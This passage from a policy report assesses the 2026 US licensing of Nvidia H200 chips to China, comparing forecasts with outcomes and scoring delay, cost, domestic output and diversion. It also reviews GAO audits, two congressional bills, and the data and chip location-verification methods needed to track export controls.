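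Beijing's split between training and running models directly weakens the dependence argument. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, so China accepted American chips for that. IFP cites an estimate that running models may account for up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, and Beijing tried to reserve that larger market for Chinese suppliers. China could therefore gain from the H200 without giving up much of Huawei's business.

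There is no sign that Huawei lost orders. It doesn't publish its order book, but it raised prices over the summer, as the first H200s were arriving, and it had enough customers but too little memory. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged in August that Chinese chips had already taken the home market. Any effect from the H200 would have been hard to see anyway, because 90,000 of them provide only about 8 per cent of the compute that Chinese chipmakers were expected to produce in 2026.

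But Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker model that complies with the export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price. If Beijing lets the cards in, they could take far more business from Huawei than the H200 did, and would be a much better test of the dependence argument.

### Forecasts against outcomes

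| Quantity | Forecast | By December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips that BIS could license | 787,000 to 1 million (IFP), 890,000 (IAPS) | 879,868 approved |
| Licensed chips delivered | Hundreds of thousands | About 30,000 to 90,000 |
| Addition to China's compute | More than 250 per cent at the cap | 3 to 8 per cent of a year's domestic output |
| US advantage in 2026-made compute | 6.7 to 1.2 times with unrestricted sales | About 16 or 17 times, before smuggling |
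| Cost of training on H200s | 1.5 times the cost on B300s | 1.5 to 3.1 times at licensed prices |

IAPS's estimate of the cap was within about 1 per cent of the number BIS approved, but deliveries fell far short. In December 2025 IFP assumed that Chinese companies would buy the H200 in volume because Beijing had not restricted it. By March IFP knew that Nvidia had paused production while waiting for Chinese import approvals, so the risk of a shortfall was visible fairly early.

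The forecasts also used low figures for Chinese production. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so if 890,000 H200s would raise China's compute by 250 per cent, the starting level must be about 360,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's later forecast for Huawei, scaled up to include other Chinese makers, is about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Even the full cap would have added only about 80 per cent to that.

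With the same correction, the American advantage in compute made in 2026 is 18 times before any imports. Adding 30,000 to 90,000 H200s lowers it to 16 or 17 times, and adding all 879,868 approved chips would have lowered it to about 10. IFP's range of 6.7 to 1.2 assumed no limit on quantity, so it was not a forecast of the capped rule.

The forecast about lost American production may have been the most accurate. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March. IFP calculated that the same memory would have been enough for 187,500 B200s, which together would perform like about 425,000 H200s. If memory was what limited production, the United States gave up at least four times as much compute as China received. That loss was less than 3 per cent of the compute that American companies were expected to make that year.

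### The scorecard

The scores compare what happened with what would have happened if BIS had kept refusing H200 licences. The confidence levels are rough judgements. High means about a 90 per cent chance that the true effect lies in the range, medium about 70 per cent and low about 50 per cent.

| Measure | Effect of the rule so far | Range | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Slightly shorter | 0 to 1 month saved | Medium |
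| Cost multiple, averaged over all compute China acquired in 2026 | Slightly lower | 0 to 0.2 lower | Medium |
| Domestic output in 2026 | Almost none | 0 to 8 per cent lower, probably near 0 | High |
| Diversion rate, as a share of all compute China acquired | Probably a little lower | 8 points lower to 1 point higher | Low |

**Delay.** The effect is not yet visible in any model, because the first large deliveries came in August and a developer needs at least six months to turn new chips into a new model. The score therefore rests on calculation. By the formula that converts compute gaps into months, 90,000 chips save China less than half a month. A company that received 10,000 of them gained more. If it previously had 50,000 H100 equivalents for research, the extra fifth saves it about one month.

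Ten thousand H200s are also too few to train the largest models. At 40 per cent utilisation they could repeat Alibaba's Qwen3-Max training run in about six weeks, but in nine months they would complete less than a fifth of a run the size of Grok 4's. The 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent could have finished a run of that size in a little over three months. The score could change quickly if Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong, because 600,000 more would save another one to two months.

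**Cost multiple.** IFP's figure of 1.5 is lower than the 2.0 to 3.1 implied by a server price of $400,000 to $500,000. Eight H200s at $27,000 each cost only $216,000, so a buyer who got that price could come close to IFP's figure. If the buyer paid the whole tariff, the multiple would rise from 1.5 to 1.9 at most. Smuggled B300s had a multiple of about 4 to 5 in November, so the few companies that got licensed chips made a real saving. But if smugglers brought in as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, licensed chips made up only 2 to 5 per cent of the compute China acquired in 2026, so they hardly changed the average multiple.

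Unofficial prices support this. Mainland sellers asked more than 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million) for an eight-chip H200 server at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. At that price the multiple is about 3.3 to 5.1, no better than for smuggled B300s. But asking prices may exaggerate the shortage. In October a university bought two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Eight cards at that price would cost 3.5 million yuan, though each card still cost more than twice the $27,000 reported for licensed orders.

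The lower limit for domestic output assumes that every H200 delivered replaced an equally powerful Chinese chip, which is very unlikely while Huawei is selling everything it can make. Beijing's purchase conditions may even have increased demand for Huawei's chips, though they probably didn't increase its output while memory was short. Confidence is high only for 2026. A few years of large H200 sales could have reduced Huawei's investment, but nobody can tell from this episode whether they would have.

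**Diversion rate.** In 2025 smugglers supplied up to 40 per cent of the compute China acquired. If smuggling continued at that level and 90,000 licensed chips were added to the total, the rate would fall to 37 per cent. If each licensed chip also replaced a smuggled one, the rate would fall to about 32 per cent. But intermediaries have moved small quantities of H200s into the mainland by indirect routes. If companies received 30,000 licensed chips and another 40,000 leaked from Hong Kong, the rate would rise by about 1 point.

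It is also unclear which of those leaked chips count as diversion. Bringing an H200 across from Hong Kong without Beijing's approval evades Chinese import limits, but it could still be a lawful export under US rules. It is diversion only if the chip goes to someone other than the user named in the licence.

### When the measures disagree

If all 879,868 approved chips had reached Chinese data centres, the diversion rate would have fallen from 40 to 23 per cent with no reduction in smuggling. The same deliveries would have saved Chinese developers about one and a half to three months. An official judged on the diversion rate would report a large success, while one judged on delay would report a clear failure. Withdrawing the licences, as Rhodium's enforcement scenario assumes, would reverse both results.

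The measures also account poorly for military access. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 per cent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some recipients only after BIS had approved their licences. McGuire, a former US official, called their share "astonishing". Deliveries to these companies do not count towards the diversion rate, because BIS authorised them.

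The measures also leave out the tariff revenue. A 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would raise about $600 million, if customs valued the chips at their sale price. They don't include the B200s that American customers may have lost, either. Someone who wants the largest possible American lead should count that loss, which could matter more than the small gain to China.

The dependence argument remains mostly untested, since few chips arrived. Its supporters can cite demand for 3.4 million chips as proof of how much Chinese developers still want American hardware. But Beijing might refuse to rely on that hardware, because Washington opened the sales in January and Nvidia ended them in November without an explanation. Dependence gives the United States leverage only if it can cut off the supply, and that possibility gives China a good reason to keep paying for Huawei's chips.

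The decision's effects were small largely because China refused most of the chips. BIS had approved enough to save Chinese developers months. The scores don't settle whether to judge officials by results or by what they could reasonably have expected. Judged by results, the rule was nearly harmless, but judged by reasonable expectations, officials are responsible for most of the 879,868 chips, with some allowance for the signs in January that Beijing would turn them away.

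## Official assessments and the data needed to track the measures

Private researchers have made most of the estimates of the controls' effects, although the US government has better records of shipments and licences. In January 2024, two senators asked for an official study of the controls' effectiveness. Audits from December 2024 and June 2025 describe how the Commerce Department runs the controls but do not estimate their effect on China.

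### What the auditors examined

In January 2024, U.S. Senators Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They asked how effective the October 2022 rule and its 2023 update had been "in preventing China from either acquiring or developing the capacity" to make advanced chips. That is a question about outcomes, but the letter's five specific questions were about BIS's progress in carrying out the rules, cooperation between agencies, allies' help against diversion, allies' own controls, and companies' trouble with compliance. An auditor could answer all five without estimating how many chips China had bought or made.

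GAO's first report, *Commerce Implemented Advanced Semiconductor Rules and Took Steps to Address Compliance Challenges* (2024), draws on public comments and on interviews with Commerce, four companies and two industry associations. It covers how BIS wrote the rules, what other agencies did and how companies tried to comply. GAO reports that BIS made the 2022 rules enforceable before the comment period ended to prevent stockpiling, but it did not measure how much Chinese companies stockpiled anyway. That figure would have been useful, because Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the month the report was published, before BIS began to enforce its new rule on memory.

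The second report, GAO's *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025), covers BIS's funding, staff and licence reviews. Funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024. The branch that writes rules and reviews licences grew from 217 positions to 218, while enforcement grew from 171 to 247. GAO also found that BIS keeps licence information in several classified and unclassified systems, and that the Defense, Energy and State departments, which review applications, cannot readily access all of it.

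That last finding also matters for measurement, because licence files are among the few records of who was supposed to receive each chip. If the reviewing agencies can't easily search them, it will be hard for anyone to match them against customs data or data centre inventories.

### A bill that asks for the effect of each control

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8287, would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report within 360 days on every US control on chips and chipmaking tools bound for China. For each control, the bureau would have to state the original goal and judge whether the control had been effective and remained so. It would also have to estimate the control's effect on China's military, chipmaking and AI capabilities, and on American companies' revenue, with quantitative evidence "to the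 maximum extent practicable". The report would be public, with an optional classified annex.

Giving the job to the State Department is sensible, since BIS would otherwise be judging its own rules, though the two would still have to coordinate. Asking for a separate effect for each control is more problematic, because the bans on memory and on tools limit production of the same Huawei chips, and a model released today may reflect several rules at once. An honest report would have to group some controls together or give very wide ranges. Because there would be only one report, it also could not show a trend.

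The bill requires the bureau to consult the chip industry. Rep. Greg Stanton, the bill's sponsor, argued in remarks published by his office that no serious assessment was possible without the industry's knowledge of its Chinese partners. He is probably right, but these companies earn money from sales to China, so the bureau should ask them for records as well as opinions.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April 2026, the last action that BillTrack50 lists. In June Stanton submitted the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the bill's main chip measures, including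 chip tracking and a say for Congress over exports, but does not mention Stanton's report. The bill is more than 4,000 pages long, so a reporting requirement could easily go unnoticed.

### A bill that turns estimates into limits

The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, would make export limits depend on official estimates of Chinese hardware. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as H.R. 8287. As of June, AIP's legislative tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*, showed no cosponsors and no further action.

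The first limit, which applies to individual chips, would let an exporter sell China a chip with up to 110 per cent of the performance of the best chip that China makes at scale. "At scale" means enough output to meet at least a quarter of yearly demand for AI hardware in China and the other countries the bill covers. If China makes no chip at that scale, BIS would have to refuse all applications.

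The result depends on how officials define demand. If they count the chips China acquired in 2025, up to 1.4 million H100 equivalents, the threshold is a quarter of that, or up to 0.35 million. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 0.38 million H100 equivalents of its Ascend 950PR in 2026, so the 950PR would just qualify. The limit would then be slightly more than half an H100, which would exclude the H200. If officials instead count the 3.4 million H200-class chips that exporters asked to send to China, the threshold is at least 0.85 million H100 equivalents and no Chinese chip qualifies.

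The second limit applies to the total. BIS would presume denial if a licence would raise "adversary AI hardware" above 5 per cent of the hardware in the United States. With a sixfold compute gap, the calculation is

*1 ÷ 6 = 17 per cent*

which is more than three times the limit. The gap would have to reach 20 before China fell to 5 per cent. Even Rhodium's strictest scenario gives a gap of only 17 in 2030.

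The bill also counts hardware differently from most published estimates. The American total includes only hardware physically in the United States and intended for use there, which leaves out American companies' data centres abroad. The other side's total covers Russia, Iran and several more countries, and includes any hardware their companies can access over a network. The table applies the test to the rough totals used for the compute gap, with 14.4 million H100 equivalents in the United States.

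| Chinese hardware counted | H100 equivalents | Share of the US base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports and domestic output | 1.20 million | 8 per cent |
| The same, plus diverted chips | 1.86 million | 13 per cent |
| The same, plus the lowest estimate of rentable chips | 2.53 million | 18 per cent |
| The same, but with the highest estimate of rentable chips | 10.86 million | 75 per cent |

China fails the test in every row, but whether it fails narrowly or by a wide margin depends on how the word "accessible" in the bill is interpreted. Counting a year's production instead could give a very different answer. Feith cites 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents from Huawei in 2026 against 6.89 million from American companies, or about 1 to 2 per cent. McGuire puts Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power that year even in his high case. With Epoch's later forecast, and counting only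 the American chips that stay in the United States, the share rises to almost 6 per cent.

The two limits conflict. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), the 110 per cent rule lets American companies keep competing where it is safe, and the bill's statement of policy includes "crowding out" Chinese chips with American ones. But China is already above the 5 per cent limit, so BIS would presume denial even for a chip that met the 110 per cent rule. An exporter might argue that no licence can "cause" China to exceed a limit it has already passed. Congress would do well to settle this in the bill's text.

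The SCALE Act would still produce useful data. It requires estimates, broken down by quarter, of the Chinese-designed and imported hardware installed in China, and of the hardware Chinese companies own abroad and can legally rent. The estimates go to congressional committees, and only the metrics have to be public. The import total would also combine smuggled chips with legal imports, so nobody could use it to calculate a diversion rate.

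### Who holds the data

| Measure | Data needed | Who holds it | Possible updates | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Dated evaluations on unpublished tests; dates when training ended | CAISI and private testers; developers | After each major release | Training dates; regular tests across all fields; an agreed counterfactual |
| Cost multiple | Server and rental prices inside and outside China; developers' mix of chips | Server makers, cloud companies, price indexes, brokers | Monthly | Completed sales rather than asking prices; quantities; subsidies |
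| Domestic output | Sales and servicing of chipmaking tools; HBM sales; wafers and yields | Toolmakers, memory makers, customs agencies; SMIC, CXMT and Huawei | Quarterly | Yields; Chinese HBM output; the origin of dies and memory |
| Diversion rate | Shipment and resale records; data centre inventories by serial number | BIS, customs, Nvidia, server makers, resellers, data centre operators | Monthly for shipments, twice a year for inventories | Resales after the first buyer; the share of smuggling nobody detects |

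Shipment records are the easiest to improve because most of them already exist. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can see these filings, but that they are not made public for commercial and security reasons. A quarterly total of AI chips by destination would replace the rough estimate of 4.3 million H100 equivalents shipped to third countries, at least for chips that leave from the United States.

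Resales are harder to follow. Nvidia sells through server builders and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. BIS's filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it should have today, which an inspector needs to know.

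BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centres in its Data Center Validated End User programme. It could extend that requirement to every large foreign buyer. The logs should also record whether the chips are running. A count of shipments would show the H200s stored in Hong Kong as a large addition to Chinese compute, even though they have not been used for training. IFP makes a similar point about the government's programme to promote AI exports, arguing that announced capacity means little if the data centres are idle.

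Foreign suppliers' records are probably a more reliable guide to China's domestic output than anything Chinese companies publish. Toolmakers know which machines they sold and which they still service. An April 2026 report from the House Select Committee on the CCP found that gaps in controls on servicing let Chinese factories keep restricted tools working. Orders for parts and repairs could therefore indicate how many machines are in use, though not their yields. Laboratories could also buy Huawei Ascend chips and open them to see who made the dies and memory, which would help distinguish domestic output from diversion.

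The cheapest way to improve the measurement of delay would be for CAISI to test the leading Chinese and American models on the same unpublished tasks at fixed intervals. Its last estimate across all fields is from July. Developers could tell CAISI confidentially when each model finished training, and CAISI could publish only the resulting lag. American companies might agree to this, but Chinese ones have little reason to.

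### What location checks could add

Checking where chips are would help most with the diversion rate. In the method that most researchers favour, a trusted server sends a short message to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

*greatest possible distance = (reply time ÷ 2) × signal speed*

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

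A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is weak evidence that it has moved, because congestion or an indirect route also causes delay. The method can therefore raise false alarms. Suppose exporters have shipped 1 million chips, and the check flags 90 per cent of the diverted ones and 2 per cent of the rest (both rates are illustrative).

| Share of chips diverted | Diverted chips flagged | False alarms | False alarms as a share of all alarms |
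| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 135,000 | 17,000 | 11 per cent |

The same check is much more useful in a country with a lot of smuggling than in one with little. Repeating it removes false alarms caused by brief network congestion, but a data centre with a permanently poor connection will keep failing. Some chips will also stop responding for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American computing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, 4,500 of the million chips would stop responding each year.

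The technology is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the network would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year, compared with a price of about $53,000 for a B300. Following up the alarms would cost more. The 19,000 false alarms in the middle row come from about 2,400 eight-chip servers, or almost ten servers for every enforcement position BIS had in 2024. Investigators would save a lot of work by treating all the alarms from one data centre as a single case.

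Physical inspections are the main alternative. According to Tavenner, researchers at CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers set out dummy servers with copied serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

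Smugglers can also get around the signal method by keeping chips offline, using unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer, or taking over one of the trusted servers. The method misses diversion between the factory and the data centre, because a chip can't respond while it is in a box. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining the method with a central registry of chips, so that BIS would know which chips should be responding.

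Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking isn't feasible at scale and that location reveals little about use, since a chip in Singapore could serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. It is right about use, and this limitation matters more now that BIS controls large rentals, which only cloud companies' customer records can reveal. Its feasibility objection looks weaker, because developers have built a basic form of location tracking for the H100 and Nvidia is preparing its own for Blackwell chips. The defence bill's tracking requirement would add legal pressure.

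A registry would also let BIS measure the diversion rate by random sampling, which could be more useful than the alarms. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. If BIS asked for 1,000 chips and 150 failed to appear, the missing share would be 15 per cent, give or take about 2 points. The range for third countries based on Epoch's estimate is 7 to 31 per cent, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. A random sample doesn't depend on anyone catching the smugglers, so it avoids that problem.

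The real margin would be wider than 2 points, because chips from one data centre tend to go missing together. Some chips counted as missing would just be broken or late. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, but CSET judges that inspections by mail are not secure enough. An owner could put the right serial number on the wrong chip, though BIS could reduce that risk by switching on each returned chip and checking its secret key.

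### Secrecy and gaming

Some of the missing data will remain unavailable. Huawei has commercial and political reasons to hide its yields, and some reason to exaggerate its output, since customers want a supplier that can deliver. Publishing an estimate can also reveal how analysts made it. For example, if American officials cited Chinese purchasing records, the buyers might stop posting them.

American secrecy is easier to reduce. Nvidia's market share is so large that publishing sales totals by country would nearly reveal its own sales in each one, but publishing them six months late would remove most of the commercial harm. For classified evidence, the government could publish an estimate based on open sources and state whether the classified range overlaps with it. Readers would then at least know whether the public estimate was badly wrong.

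Companies and officials will try to influence any published number that has consequences. Nvidia designed chips around the first performance threshold, and BIS took a year to change it. Under the SCALE Act, the Commerce Department couldn't change its metrics until two years after the first assessment, or almost three years after the bill became law. The freeze would stop officials from choosing a new metric whenever the old one produced inconvenient results, but it would also give chip designers much longer to exploit a weakness in the metrics.

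The SCALE Act would also give American exporters a reason to favour high estimates of Chinese production, which raise the 110 per cent limit, and opponents of sales a reason to favour low ones. Publishing all four measures together would make it harder for officials to take credit for a diversion rate that fell only because they had approved more licences. CAISI's use of unpublished test questions is a good model for measuring delay, and BIS could likewise keep secret which chips it will sample next.

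### Ranges and revisions

An official release should give each measure as a central estimate with a 90 per cent range, and state the period, the unit and the denominator. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that compute cost Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would have without the controls, a multiple of 1.6. The multiple for smuggled B300s in November 2026 was about 4 to 5. The first multiple is an average over all compute and the second is for the most expensive source, so the difference between them does not show that the cost of the controls rose.

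Official assessments should show old estimates beside new ones, as statistical agencies do for economic growth, and give a reason for each revision. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than about 200,000 AI chips that year, while later estimates reached about 800,000. Part of that difference comes from new evidence, and part probably comes from different definitions of what counts as Huawei's production, because many of its chips contained dies made in Taiwan. A revision table would list changes in evidence and changes in definition separately.

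Some revisions will follow from a single fact. Epoch's forecast of 0.88 million H100 equivalents from Huawei in 2026 includes 0.12 million from chips with Chinese HBM. If no Chinese company turns out to have made HBM in quantity, the estimate should fall to 0.76 million, with a note that only the memory assumption changed. When a definition changes, the agency should also recalculate earlier years. The November rule on remote access is one such change, so the agency should report the diversion rate both with and without rentals for a few years.

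The agency should also check its ranges against what it later learns. About nine in ten of its 90 per cent ranges should contain the final figure, and if only six in ten do, it should widen later ranges. Nobody will observe the true delay, but analysts can score forecasts of licensed deliveries, server prices and test results.

Errors in an estimate are harder to undo once a legal limit depends on it. Under the SCALE Act, the performance limit could not fall from one year to the next unless the Commerce Department certified that a specific security threat required it. If officials overestimated Huawei's production in the first year, they could correct the estimate in the second, but the higher export limit would normally remain. A clause allowing the limit to fall when the estimate is revised down would solve this.
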